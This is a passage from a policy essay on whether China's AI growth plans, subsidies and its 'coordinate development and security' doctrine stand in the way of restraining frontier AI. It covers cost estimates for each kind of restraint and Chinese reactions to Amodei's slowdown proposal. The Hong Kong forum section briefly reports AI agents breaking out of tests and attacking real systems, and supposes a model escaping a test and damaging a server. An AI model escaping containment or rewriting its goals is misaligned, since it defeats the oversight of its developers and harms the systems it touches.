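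Some subsidy schemes already collect the kind of information needed to enforce a limit on training. *关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026), from Shanghai's economic commission (上海市经济信息化委), asks applicants to list each job's chips, the model's size, the amount of training data, and the start and finish times to the second. Reviewers can check these entries against the original computer logs. The commission wants to prevent fraud, and its example uses at most 128 chips. But a regulator could ask for the same record of a much larger run and use it to decide whether the developer had to stop for safety tests.

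Governments also attach conditions to the money. Model vouchers cover only foundation models registered with the CAC, and Beijing won't subsidise hardware that the state considers insecure. A rule that denied cheap power or state-run chips to developers that skipped safety tests would extend this practice. But the strongest developers need subsidies least, so they could most easily ignore the condition.

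For the same reason, a switch confined to state data centres would not reach much of frontier AI development. Private companies have their own sites, and Bloomberg's sources did not know how a national network would work alongside them. RAND also reports that Chinese AI firms have built data centres abroad, in countries including Mexico and Malaysia, where orders to China Mobile would have no effect. Within China, state companies run the grid, so the government could stop training at private sites it had not funded by threatening their electricity supply.

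## How much of China's economic growth rests on AI?

Data centres and subsidies give particular companies and cities a stake in AI. The national leadership would have a similar stake if restraint put its growth targets out of reach. Whether restraint would do so depends on how much growth the targets require and how much of that growth comes from AI.

### The growth targets

Premier Li Qiang said the 2026 growth target of 4.5 to 5 percent left room for structural adjustment, risk prevention and reform, according to Jiemian's *China sets 2026 GDP growth target at about 4.5%–5%* (2026). The five-year plan gives no growth number. But Zheng Bei, a deputy head of the NDRC, said its wording contains a quantitative requirement because the plan also aims to double 2020's GDP per person by 2035, according to 环球网, the Chinese-language site of the Global Times.

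An official book on the plan puts the required growth at 4.17 percent a year from 2026 to 2035. At that pace, the economy would be about 50 percent larger in 2035 than in 2025. Reuters, which reviewed the book, reports that the 4.17 percent figure assumes a population shrinking by about 0.2 percent a year and a 2035 GDP per person above $20,000.

The 2035 goal therefore requires less growth than the bottom of this year's range. If China grew by 4.5 percent a year until 2030, 3.8 percent a year would be enough afterwards. But Shearing (2026), in *AI now a key driver of growth*, warns that an ageing population and other structural problems could push growth down to 2 percent a year in the 2030s. If growth fell that far from 2031, China would need about 6.4 percent a year until then to meet the goal, but it grew by 4.6 percent in the first nine months of 2026, according to Free Press Journal's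 *China GDP Growth Beats Estimates At 4.5% In Jul-Sep Quarter* (2026).

### What share of GDP is 1.2 trillion yuan?

The industry ministry puts the core AI industry at 1.2 trillion yuan, about 0.9 percent of China's 2025 GDP of 140.19 trillion yuan (NDRC, 2026). The true share is almost certainly smaller. The ministry did not define its figure, but Chinese estimates of an industry's "scale" usually add up companies' sales, while GDP counts only value added, which is sales minus the cost of what a company buys from others. A company that buys chips and parts for 70,000 yuan and sells the finished server for 100,000 adds 30,000 yuan to GDP. A sales total counts the full 100,000, and counts the chips again if their maker is also an AI company. If value added were a third of sales, the core industry would be about 0.3 percent of GDP.

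Officials expect much more by 2030. Zheng Shanjie, the head of the NDRC, projected that AI-related industries would exceed 10 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026). If GDP grows 4.5 percent a year, it will be about 175 trillion yuan in 2030 at 2025 prices. Ten trillion would be almost 6 percent of that if it were all value added, and about 2 percent if only a third were. The forecasts also use different definitions. CCID, a research institute under the industry ministry, expects 12.6 trillion yuan from the core industry alone, according to Invest in China's *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030*.

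### What AI adds to growth now

A small industry can still contribute a lot to growth if it is expanding quickly and buys from other industries. Official statistics have no separate category for AI, as Nomura's *Quantifying Asia's AI Exposure* (2026) points out, so economists have to estimate its contribution indirectly.

Lu Zhe, chief economist at Soochow Securities, tried two methods in Yicai's *AI Could Add Up to 0.5 Percentage Point to China's GDP Growth* (2026). Looking only at AI investment and imports, he estimated that AI added 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025. When he also traced AI's effect on suppliers and customers, the estimate rose to 0.4 points, with 0.4 to 0.5 possible in 2026. Caixin Global's *China Must Look Beyond AI to Fix Its Deep Macroeconomic Flaws* (2026) puts the gain at roughly 0.3 points in 2026, from about 1.2 trillion yuan of spending on computing, power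 grids and data centres. (This is investment, and matches the size of the core industry only by coincidence.)

Shearing, chief economist at Capital Economics, attributes more than half of the growth between the first and second quarters of 2026 to AI, directly or indirectly. If that share held for a year at official growth rates, AI would add over 2 percentage points to growth, more than four times Lu's highest estimate. Shearing admits that precision is difficult, and a single quarter is a short period to judge by.

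Exports may explain part of the gap. Lu found that China sold 1.5 trillion yuan of AI-related products abroad in the first four months of 2026, 37 percent more than a year earlier. Calcalist (2026) reports that these exports added 1.1 percentage points to nominal growth, which includes price rises, compared with 0.4 points in the whole of 2025. Much of the demand comes from American companies building data centres.

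Official statistics can't settle how much of China's growth rests on AI. *China's new growth drivers gain ground* (Global Times, 2026) reports that a deputy head of the statistics bureau said in October that "new growth drivers" had produced over 40 percent of growth so far in 2026, but that figure includes high-end manufacturing and modern services. *AI Drives Economic Growth But Its Impact Is Limited* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Lu Ting, Nomura's chief China economist, warned in June against overestimating AI's effect. It seems safe to say that AI adds at least 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, and it may be adding well over 1 point while the export boom lasts.

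### What each grade of restraint would cost

Dividing that contribution between making models, using them and selling hardware abroad gives a rough idea of what restraint would cost. The estimates below rest on four assumptions:

- Ten frontier laboratories each spend 10 billion yuan a year on training, or 100 billion in total. This is probably generous, since 10 billion would pay for more than 40 runs using 10,000 chips for 90 days at 10 yuan per chip-hour.
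- The core industry's sales grow by 25 percent a year, the middle of the range Lu uses, and a third of the extra sales is value added. That makes 100 billion yuan.
- Wider use of AI adds 0.2 percent of GDP a year, or 280 billion yuan. This is the low end of the boost that Goldman Sachs' *What Advanced AI Means for China's Economic Outlook* expects from generative AI by 2030.
- Companies and governments invest 1.2 trillion yuan a year in AI infrastructure, as in the Caixin Global estimate.

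| Restraint, for one year | What China loses | Yuan | Points of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on use: a person must approve risky actions by agents | A tenth of the gains from new sales and wider use | 38 billion | 0.03 |
| Limit on use: no new uses of AI anywhere in the economy | All of those gains, and half of AI investment | 980 billion | 0.7 |
| Conditions on release: a three-month delay for each new model | A quarter of the gains from new sales | 25 billion | 0.02 |
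| Capability threshold: laboratories pause for six months | Half of training spending | 50 billion | 0.04 |
| Halt to frontier training, with the chips put to other work | All training spending | 100 billion | 0.07 |
| Halt to frontier training, with some data centres cancelled | All training spending, and a quarter of AI investment | 400 billion | 0.3 |

These estimates are illustrations, not forecasts, and the larger ones are probably too high because they don't subtract imported chips, which add nothing to China's GDP. Changing any one assumption would change the figures, but it would be hard to reverse the order of the two extremes. Even if the laboratories spent three times as much on training, halting it would cost less than a third as much as freezing new uses.

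Very few companies train frontier models, and they sell relatively little. Chen Ling of Johns Hopkins told CNA that DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, "doesn't earn that much money" and can't be a pillar of growth. Using AI, by contrast, involves factories, shops, offices and the data centres that serve them. MNI's *China's 2026 GDP Growth Likely CNY6 Trillion* (2026) reports that Zheng Shanjie expected GDP to rise by more than 6 trillion yuan in 2026. A training halt that kept the chips in use would cost less than 2 percent of that increase, and a freeze on new uses of AI would cost about a sixth.

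A halt by China alone would also leave most hardware exports unaffected, since foreign customers would still want servers, memory and power equipment. An international halt could reduce those exports if it led American companies to build fewer data centres. If China's AI-related exports fell by a tenth, the country would lose about 450 billion yuan of sales a year at the early 2026 rate, or about 0.3 percent of GDP before subtracting imported parts. The coordinated slowdown that American executives proposed could therefore reduce China's growth more than a pause by China alone.

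Shearing thinks most of the productivity gains from AI are still to come, so a halt lasting many years would do more economic damage each year as Chinese companies fell behind foreign ones. But an economy otherwise growing by 4.5 percent a year could lose 0.3 points every year and still just reach the 2035 goal. The yearly target would be at risk sooner. With growth at 4.6 percent in 2026, a loss of 0.3 points would have taken China below its target range.

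### The case that leaders can't spare even a little growth

Outside technology and exports, China's economy is weak. In the first nine months of 2026, property investment fell by 20.6 percent and total fixed investment by 7.2 percent. Retail sales rose by only 1.1 percent, while high-tech manufacturing grew by 14.3 percent, according to Financial Express' *China's economy grew 4.5% in Q3* (2026). The statistics bureau warned that insufficient domestic demand "remains prominent".

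Goldman Sachs' *China's Economy Expected to Grow in 2026 Amid Surging Exports* estimates that the property slump cut China's growth by around 2 percentage points in both 2024 and 2025, and forecasts that the drag will ease by half a point a year. By that estimate, the slump subtracts several times as much growth as Lu Zhe thinks AI adds. A leader choosing between sectors might reasonably conclude that AI is one of the few still worth backing, and that this is the wrong time to tell investors it is dangerous.

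But the same weakness limits how much AI can add to growth. Rhodium Group's *China's "New" Strategic Industries Will Not Produce 5% GDP Growth* compares old and new industries using official data on what each buys and sells. Property, some infrastructure and petrol cars shrank from 23 to 17 percent of GDP between 2023 and 2025. Electric vehicles, batteries, solar power, AI, robotics and new power construction together grew only from 5.5 to 6.3 percent. Rhodium concludes that these industries are too small to produce 5 percent growth, and that China will depend even more on exports. If Rhodium is right, Beijing will probably have to accept slower growth whether or not it restrains AI.

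A halt could still cost more than the table suggests if investors react badly. Citi describes a "K-shaped" economy, in which AI-related companies lift the stock market and headline GDP while household confidence stays low. If Beijing stopped frontier training, shareholders might fear a wider crackdown and sell, and companies might then postpone projects the rules did not cover. A one-third cut in AI investment would remove 400 billion yuan, four times the laboratories' assumed spending on training. Weak growth has swayed officials before, helping persuade them to loosen AI regulation in 2023.

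How badly markets reacted would depend on what Beijing announced. Citi (2026) notes that chip, hardware and materials companies have replaced internet platforms as the stock market's leaders. Many of these companies can sell equipment for running existing models, or sell abroad. Beijing could reassure their shareholders by limiting only the largest training runs and promising to keep building data centres. A vague warning about AI in general would be much riskier.

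Beijing has also loosened its growth target already. Rhodium describes 5 percent as the target in recent years, and this year's range allows for less. Li Qiang gave risk prevention as one of the reasons. He was not referring to AI, but leaders set a new target every year and could use the same reasoning to make room for a pause.

### Jobs pull the other way

Growth matters politically in China partly because it creates jobs, and AI may produce growth without creating many. Rhodium found that the median listed chip company it surveyed had 830 employees, compared with 20,174 at the median cement company. Construction and property employed 87 million people in 2023, so even a very successful AI industry could not absorb many of the workers those sectors are losing.

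In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan describes how quickly official attention to AI's effect on jobs has grown. In early 2024 he asked about a dozen Chinese specialists who inform government and company policy to rank seven AI risks over the coming decade, and they put jobs sixth. When he asked again in early 2026, jobs came second, almost level with misinformation. He calls the surveys very unscientific, but he saw the same change in policy documents and state media.

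Several influential people in Chinese AI policy told Sheehan that a dispute in Wuhan had been a turning point. In June 2024, as Baidu expanded its driverless taxis there, a local taxi company published a letter accusing technology companies of taking drivers' "rice bowls", or livelihoods. The complaint spread online, especially after one of the cars hit a pedestrian. Sheehan also heard that drivers had paralysed the service by booking cars and then cancelling, but he could find no record of it. He thinks an organised protest would help explain why officials reacted so strongly, because the Party watches collective action closely.

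Concrete policy has come slowly. A few months after the State Council asked for employment risk assessments in AI Plus, a standards body published voluntary guidance on how to carry them out. In January 2026 the labour ministry promised documents on AI and employment, but Sheehan had seen none two months later. The five-year plan, in EUCLERA's translation, includes a survey mechanism to track AI's effect on employment, a promise of help for workers changing jobs, and a target of keeping urban unemployment below 5.5 percent. The rate was 5.2 percent in September 2026, so officials can't yet cite it as evidence of a crisis.

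The strongest measure so far came from a labour dispute in Beijing, where an arbitrator ruled that a company could not dismiss a worker just because AI could do the job. The city's labour bureau publicised the case, and a Xinhua commentary argued that employers were passing the ordinary risks of new technology on to workers. Sheehan guesses that the authorities want to slow the transition to gain time. They have fewer alternatives than some governments because Xi has repeatedly warned against "welfarism", his term for overly generous welfare.

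Worry about jobs gives Beijing a motive for restraint even if it doesn't believe humans could lose control of AI. But this motive mostly supports limits on use, the grade of restraint that could reduce growth the most if applied broadly and that conflicts most directly with AI Plus. An official who wants to protect taxi drivers needs to restrict driverless cars, because stopping a laboratory from training its next model would not help drivers whom existing systems can already replace.

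## How do Chinese leaders and experts weigh development against safety?

Chinese leaders rarely say they must choose between safety and growth. The Party's doctrine is to "coordinate development and security" (统筹发展和安全), on the view that each supports the other. The word translated as "security", *anquan*, also means safety, so the doctrine covers accidents as well as hostile threats. Officials can cite it to argue for either faster AI development or tighter control.

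### Where the doctrine comes from

Deng Xiaoping, who opened China's economy to markets, put growth first, declaring in 1992 that development was "the hard truth". Xi Jinping gave security more equal weight. In April 2014, at the first meeting of the Party's new National Security Commission, he called development the foundation of security and security the condition for development. In 2020 the Central Committee called for coordinating the two in its proposals for the previous five-year plan.

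The saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security (不发展是最大的不安全) keeps only the first half of Xi's formula. Its origin is unclear. People in the Party and in technology companies usually cite it to argue against heavy regulation. Xi came close to it in May 2014, when he told an Asian security summit in Shanghai that for most Asian countries development was the greatest security. He was talking about poverty and regional conflict, but the argument applies easily to AI.

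The Ideas Letter's *The People's Republic of Techno-Optimists* suggests why the argument appeals to people. It links Chinese attitudes to AI with the Century of Humiliation, the period from the 1840s to the 1940s when foreign powers repeatedly defeated a China that had been slow to industrialise. To someone who starts from that history, falling behind in a major technology is a danger China has already experienced, while losing control of an AI system is still only a prediction.

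Official documents don't go as far as the saying. The Chinese government's May 2025 white paper on national security calls for a "dynamic balance" between development and security, which lets the leadership shift priority between them without changing the doctrine. Another heading in the paper puts political security, meaning the Party's hold on power, ahead of every other kind.

On AI specifically, State Security Minister Chen Yixin summarised Xi's views in September 2026 by writing that innovation is the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement" (David Cowhig's translation). By this formula, China should develop AI as fast as it can while meeting a minimum standard of security.

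The formula and the saying can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose tests found that a new Chinese model could help an amateur attack a power grid. If security is a minimum requirement, the developer has to fix the model before releasing it, whatever the delay costs. An official who believes the saying would reply that the delay also harms security, because it leaves China weaker than a rival with the same ability. The doctrine can't settle this disagreement because nobody has publicly defined the minimum level of security.

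### Xi on winning and on risk

Xi made his fullest statement on AI before 2026 at a Politburo study session in April 2025, its second on the subject. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) translates Xinhua's summary. Xi wanted China to "win superiority in the field of AI" by mastering high-end chips and basic software, supported by measures ranging from tax policy and government purchasing to AI education at every level of schooling. He also said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges", and called for faster work on laws and ethical standards and for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

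Only one of the summary's six paragraphs on his speech is mainly about risk. That is a crude measure, but the content also suggests that he puts development ahead of safety. His safety tools are for monitoring AI and responding when something goes wrong, and none of them would slow its development.

Chinese leaders' concern about AI's risks is sincere and goes back to at least October 2018, when Xi told a Politburo session on AI to study and guard against the technology's potential risks. The People's Daily quoted that instruction at the start of a June 2026 article on AI and national security. Xi's language has also become more technical. In July 2026 he gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which DigiChina's *Forum* took as a sign of how much the government cared about the subject. He called on the audience to "attach great importance to the various endogenous and derivative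 risks" of AI, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Endogenous risks come from the technology itself, such as a model behaving in ways its developers did not intend. Derivative risks come from how people use it. ChinaTalk concluded that Xi had put technical AI safety at the top of the policy agenda, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from one passage in a speech that also promoted openness.

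At a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian in June 2026, Premier Li Qiang warned of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. He said the consequences could be serious if governance failed to keep pace.

Li was describing a problem that also worries Dario Amodei of Anthropic, that AI is advancing faster than the rules and safeguards around it. Amodei wants AI to slow down until the safeguards catch up, while Li wants governments to regulate faster. Li's approach would not sacrifice growth, but it works only if officials can write and enforce rules as quickly as companies can train models.

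Lower-ranking officials repeat the doctrine with little variation. China Daily (2025) reported that Vice-Minister of Justice Li Mingzheng said at an internet conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that development and security must advance together. Officials at the same event called for precise legal "red lines" for AI.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin published his essay on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, a Chinese government magazine that the CAC manages. His six risks are:

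- political security: hostile forces use deepfakes, AI-written text and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict
- cyberattacks: new American models make it cheaper and faster to find software flaws and exploit them
- espionage and leaks: foreign agencies use AI to collect secrets, and Chinese users feed sensitive data into foreign products
- monopoly: countries that lead in AI use "national security" as a reason to restrict exports, control standards and keep their models closed
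- social governance: opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions amplify prejudice and blur responsibility, while the law lags behind
- warfare: AI changes how armies find and strike targets, as in the American and Israeli conflict with Iran

In five of Chen's six risk categories, most of the danger comes from a foreign or hostile actor. Only the social risks come mainly from ordinary use of the technology. Loss of human control isn't one of the six categories. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* describes Chen's concerns as political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry.

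Most of these risks give Beijing a reason to move faster. A country that fears foreign cyber models will want its own, to find the flaws in its systems before an attacker does. A country that fears foreign military AI will also want its own. The first risk, that deepfakes could set off unrest, is different. Chen introduced it with figures on how far AI has spread in China, including more than 500 million users, a number that AI Plus is meant to increase. If such unrest occurred, the security ministry would have a reason to restrict what people do with AI, even if it wanted Chinese laboratories to keep training stronger models.

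Chen's remedies also strengthen the case for spending. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, he proposed a platform for supervising AI security and regular guidance for companies. He also wanted more research on chips and software and faster construction of the Eastern Data, Western Computing network. By treating data centres as a protection against AI risk, the doctrine can deepen lock-in, because anyone who wants to cut them has to persuade the security minister as well as the economic planners.

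China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) covered the part of Chen's essay on preventing risk for foreign readers. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, discussed the essay alongside Beijing's reaction to Amodei, whose own essay had appeared the day before. But Chen did not mention the American proposals, and The Business Times found no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing. His essay is evidence of how the ministry ranks dangers, not a reply to Amodei.

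### What Amodei proposed

American AI executives had talked about slowing down for months before September. In June and July 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, several Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies said that safety might require it. Chinese news outlets covered some of these statements, but they prompted no official reaction, according to Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*

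In his essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei argued for slowing the development of new models and said this would eventually need China's cooperation. But he also wrote that America's ability to slow down depended on its lead over authoritarian governments, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. To protect that lead, he wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one.

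The further ahead American companies are, the longer they could pause before Chinese companies caught up. A hypothetical nine-month lead would allow a pause of up to nine months, and if export controls stretched the lead to 18 months, the pause could be twice as long. Amodei sees the controls as a way to gain time for safety work, but from Beijing they seem to gain that time by slowing China's progress.

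### How Beijing replied

Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered on 14 September that AI affects the well-being of all humanity and that its development should be open, inclusive and ethical, according to Exame's *Chefe de espionagem da China alerta que IA pode ameaçar segurança política* (2026). The ministry added that fearmongering, confrontation and unfair competition would only disrupt global AI governance, according to the Greek news site Enikos, citing the Guardian. Guo did not argue that slowing down would hurt China's economy, and he did not deny that advanced AI could be dangerous.

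The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War script" that used the language of safety to disguise measures to contain China. Editorials there and in China Daily also accused American companies of exaggerating the Chinese threat to justify export controls, heavy spending and rules that would keep out smaller American competitors. Sheehan and Zhuang found that the criticism focused overwhelmingly on how Amodei talked about China, and only lightly on slowing down. They argue that if someone combines a technology proposal with an attack on the Party, the Party will always respond to the attack.

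Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, raised a different objection in Global Times' *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*: he doubted that any company would keep its word. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said. Because his objection concerns trust and enforcement, inspections or monitoring of large data centres could in principle address it. The same objection would apply to a proposal from Beijing as much as to one from San Francisco.

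The Global Times article argues that a slowdown would lock in an American lead. But it also cites Stanford's AI Index, which puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at just 2.7 percent, as a sign that American companies are nervous. Freezing a gap that small would do China little harm. The argument makes more sense if the real gap is larger, or if the fear is that Amodei's export controls could widen it.

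Earlier reactions also suggest that the terms of the proposal mattered more than the idea. In February 2026 Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave an interview on superintelligence to a People's Daily commentator. China Daily published it under the headline *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry* (2026). State media carried a Chinese scientist's case for caution when it came without a demand for export controls. The comparison is limited because Zeng was discussing a distant kind of AI and nobody was asking Beijing to act.

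Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Guardian that China was certainly not open to a slowdown on American companies' terms. He said Beijing sees AI as a core capability of national sovereignty and won't risk the progress it has made in closing the gap. A government could hold that view even if it had no targets for AI use or output.

Despite the exchange of insults, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, thought Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people assume. He pointed to the updated national safety framework, published the same week, which covers autonomous agents, cyber threats and self-improving systems.

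Sheehan and Zhuang reach a similar conclusion about the wider community of Chinese engineers and policy advisers. They describe its mood as scepticism, which leaves room for persuasion. Most of the doubts concern Amodei's motives or whether a slowdown could work. Some influential policy advisers told them privately that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response. This evidence is useful but biased, because people who talk to American researchers about AI safety are probably more open to cooperation than those who don't. The advisers also don't make the final decisions.

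### The September summit

Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that experts expected no deal from the summit, and that both leaders seemed uninterested in slowing down AI, perhaps even hostile to it. Trump had called fears of human extinction from AI a "scam". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also stressed the need to stay ahead.

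Little seems to have come of the AI dialogue and incident channel the two governments agreed on in Washington. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relays South China Morning Post reporting, describes the status of both as unclear. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng apparently held no follow-up meeting on AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November.

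The American refusal is relevant to lock-in because the United States has no equivalent of AI Plus. Washington publicly cited competition with China, and competition with the United States would probably be reason enough for Beijing to refuse. The comparison is imperfect because American companies have invested far more in AI than Chinese ones, and American politicians have their own reasons to protect an AI boom. Still, it makes it harder to argue that China's plans are the main cause of its refusal.

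### Three views in Hong Kong

On 2 December 2026, three universities from Hong Kong, Beijing and Singapore held a forum on AI governance at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. 谢 (2026), in *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*, quotes the university's council chairman, Harry Shum (沈向洋), as saying that the question had moved from what AI can do to what it should do. By then Amodei had written another essay setting out five principles for AI legislation, and Altman had also called for caution. Both said their companies had slowed internal development in recent months.

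Gao Wen, who directs the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said, "Development is paramount." He argued that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry and should work on making AI trustworthy.

But Gao accepted limits on systems that could go beyond their original design limits and on systems that could rewrite their own goals. This is a capability threshold, a stricter form of restraint than anything China now requires. A literal reading of "beyond their original design limits" could cover most frontier models, because large models often pick up abilities their developers didn't specifically design, while a narrow reading might cover no existing system.

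Gao's rule on goals would also miss much of the panel's discussion, which was about self-improving AI, or recursive self-improvement. The rule would not cover a system that writes most of the code for the next model while people still choose its goals. Amodei's new principles include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which could slow such a system even if nobody had lost control of it. The two men could agree that some systems are too dangerous to build but disagree about when to intervene.

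Xue Lan, dean of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. This is a practical problem for Gao, because a rule against models that can change their own goals comes too late if a developer discovers that ability only after training. Regulators would have to require tests during training or set the limit well below the level they fear. Either approach would slow some harmless projects.

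Gong Ke, who runs a research institute on China's AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces, not powerful people with vested interests, should set the pace of AI. He called AI an engineering system built by humans, not an uncontrollable force of nature. He distrusted the American executives who warn about AI and doubted that the danger is as great as they claim.

Gong compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. Aviation regulators must certify a new aircraft design before an airline can fly passengers in it, and they can ground a whole fleet if they suspect it is unsafe. China's regulator was the first to ground the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes. Regulating AI the same way would mean setting conditions on the release of models and being able to withdraw those already in use, which may be more than Gong intended. The analogy is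 weaker for training, because a dangerous aircraft harms nobody while it is being built in a hangar, whereas AI agents have already broken out of tests and attacked real systems.

Chinese specialists could also challenge Gong's demand for evidence. In Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt* (2026), Dong Yinpeng of the AI safety company Fangcun AI argued that waiting for damage before fixing a weakness could bring serious losses, since some models can already carry out attacks on their own. Dong's company sells safety services, so he benefits from concern about risk. But if he is right, Gong might not get the evidence he wants until the first large accident.

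Gong's most practical proposal was mandatory incident reporting. He said China and the United States should agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents each must report. Otherwise, if a Chinese laboratory's model escaped a test and damaged a server in Shenzhen, the laboratory might treat the accident as a domestic matter, although American developers could learn from it. Mandatory reporting would not itself slow training, but it could produce the evidence that Gong considers a fair basis for slowing it.

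### Which refusals come from the growth plans?

China's reasons for hesitating to restrain advanced AI matter because each would take something different to overcome. An offer on equal terms could ease suspicion of the United States, and a serious accident could convince people who doubt the danger. But a government tied to its own industrial policy would hesitate even if it trusted the Americans and believed in the danger.

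| Who | Main reason given | What might answer it | Evidence of lock-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | Suspicion of American motives | Terms that treat both countries alike | No |
| Global Times and China Daily editorials | Suspicion of American motives | A proposal without export controls | No |
| Ma Jihua | Suspicion, and doubt that anyone would comply | Inspections both sides trust | No |
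| Gao Wen | Development comes first | Proof that a limit leaves most AI work alone | Some |
| Gong Ke | Doubt about the risk, and distrust of the companies | Incident reports and test results | Little |

Chen Yixin and Xue Lan aren't in the table because neither, in the accounts of what they wrote or said, rejected a slowdown.

Gao comes closest to making the growth argument. But "development is paramount" restates a Party principle much older than the AI plans, and in his reported remarks he does not cite AI Plus, the 2030 goal or a growth target. His laboratory depends on state support for AI research, which gives him a professional interest in expansion. The plans might have strengthened that interest, but he would probably favour development without them.

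Industrial policy may have a stronger influence than the public record shows. A spokesman has every reason to blame American hostility rather than admit that local governments have borrowed too much to stop building data centres. Officials may also have rejected a slowdown partly because their plans assume continued growth in AI, without ever discussing the conflict between the two. Statements made for foreign audiences are poor evidence either way.

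The autumn debate is weak evidence of lock-in because Amodei had attached export controls to his plan, so Beijing could reject it without weighing growth against safety. A better test would be an American government offer to limit frontier training equally in both countries, with inspections and no new restrictions on chips. If Beijing rejected that offer and cited its adoption targets or data centres, the case for lock-in would be much stronger.

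## Has Beijing set its growth goals aside before?

Nobody has made Beijing such an offer, so the best evidence is what its leaders did when other aims conflicted with growth. Between 2020 and 2022 they damaged several large and profitable industries. But in 2023 they published strict draft rules for generative AI and then weakened most of them within three months.

### Ant, Alibaba and the tutoring companies

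In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the e-commerce group Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Alibaba's payments affiliate, Ant Group, was about to raise roughly $34 billion in the largest share sale in history. Regulators stopped the sale two days before trading was due to start. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) attributes the decision to Xi himself.

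In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, about 4 percent of its domestic sales in 2019. Alibaba could afford the fine, but its shareholders lost far more, because the share price fell by over two-thirds between October 2020 and October 2022. The pandemic and rising American interest rates explain part of the fall, but investors had also learned that the Party could turn on any technology company. In July 2021 the CAC began investigating the ride-hailing company Didi, just after it listed in New York.

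That same month Beijing ordered companies that taught school subjects for profit to become non-profits and barred them from raising money on the stock market. Singer and Sheehan value the industry at tens of billions of dollars, and some estimates at the time reached $100 billion. New Oriental, one of the largest companies, dismissed 60,000 people. The official reasons were pupils' workload and the cost to parents. Singer and Sheehan think the leadership put ideological control first and accepted what it saw as short-term losses.

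The leadership could absorb those losses and still meet its growth target. The target for 2021 was over 6 percent, and the economy grew by 8.4 percent. In 2026, growth has been running about a tenth of a percentage point above the bottom of the target range. The crackdown therefore shows that Beijing will sacrifice companies, but not that it will accept missing a growth target.

As growth weakened in 2022, officials began promising to finish their investigations. Regulators closed the main case against Ant in July 2023 with a fine of about $1 billion, and Ma attended Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs in February 2025. The tutoring ban remains, though officials have enforced it less strictly since about 2024.

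### The borrowing limits on property developers

Property was a much bigger target. In August 2020 regulators set three limits for large developers, known as the "three red lines":

- liabilities of no more than 70 percent of assets, leaving out advance payments from home buyers
- net debt no larger than the owners' equity
- enough cash to cover short-term debt

A developer that broke all three limits could not borrow any more, while one that met all three could increase its debt by up to 15 percent a year. The limits were harsher than they look, because a developer with 100 billion yuan of assets and 80 billion of liabilities would have to sell about 33 billion of assets and repay debt to bring its liabilities down to 70 percent of its assets. When many developers have to sell at once, prices fall and the ratios get worse.

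Property, together with construction and its suppliers, then made up around a quarter of China's GDP. The core AI industry makes up under 1 percent by the official count. Evergrande, a developer with liabilities of about $300 billion, defaulted in December 2021. Annual sales of new buildings fell from about 18 trillion yuan in 2021 to under 10 trillion in 2024. The borrowing limits started the squeeze, but sales also fell because China had built too many homes for a shrinking population.

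Beijing began to retreat in November 2022, when regulators encouraged banks to resume lending to developers and to extend developers' existing loans. In 2024 the central bank offered cheap funding for purchases of unsold homes. The market still didn't recover, and property investment was falling by a fifth in 2026.

This is the strongest precedent for the view that growth commitments aren't binding. Leaders knowingly restricted the largest sector of the economy to prevent a financial crisis. But they probably didn't expect the slump to last so long, and officials who lived through it may be more reluctant to restrict another industry that supports growth.

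The two retreats also differed in who lost money. Ant's investors and the owners of tutoring companies were private, and many were foreign. Property losses hit households, banks and local governments, whose income from land sales fell by more than 40 percent between 2021 and 2024. In the AI industry, the frontier laboratories are mostly private companies, so halting their training would be more like the Ant case. But many data centres belong to cities and state companies, which would press for relief much as local governments did when land sales fell.

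### Two pauses for safety

Neither the crackdown nor the borrowing limits was meant to protect people from a dangerous technology. Two other episodes come closer.

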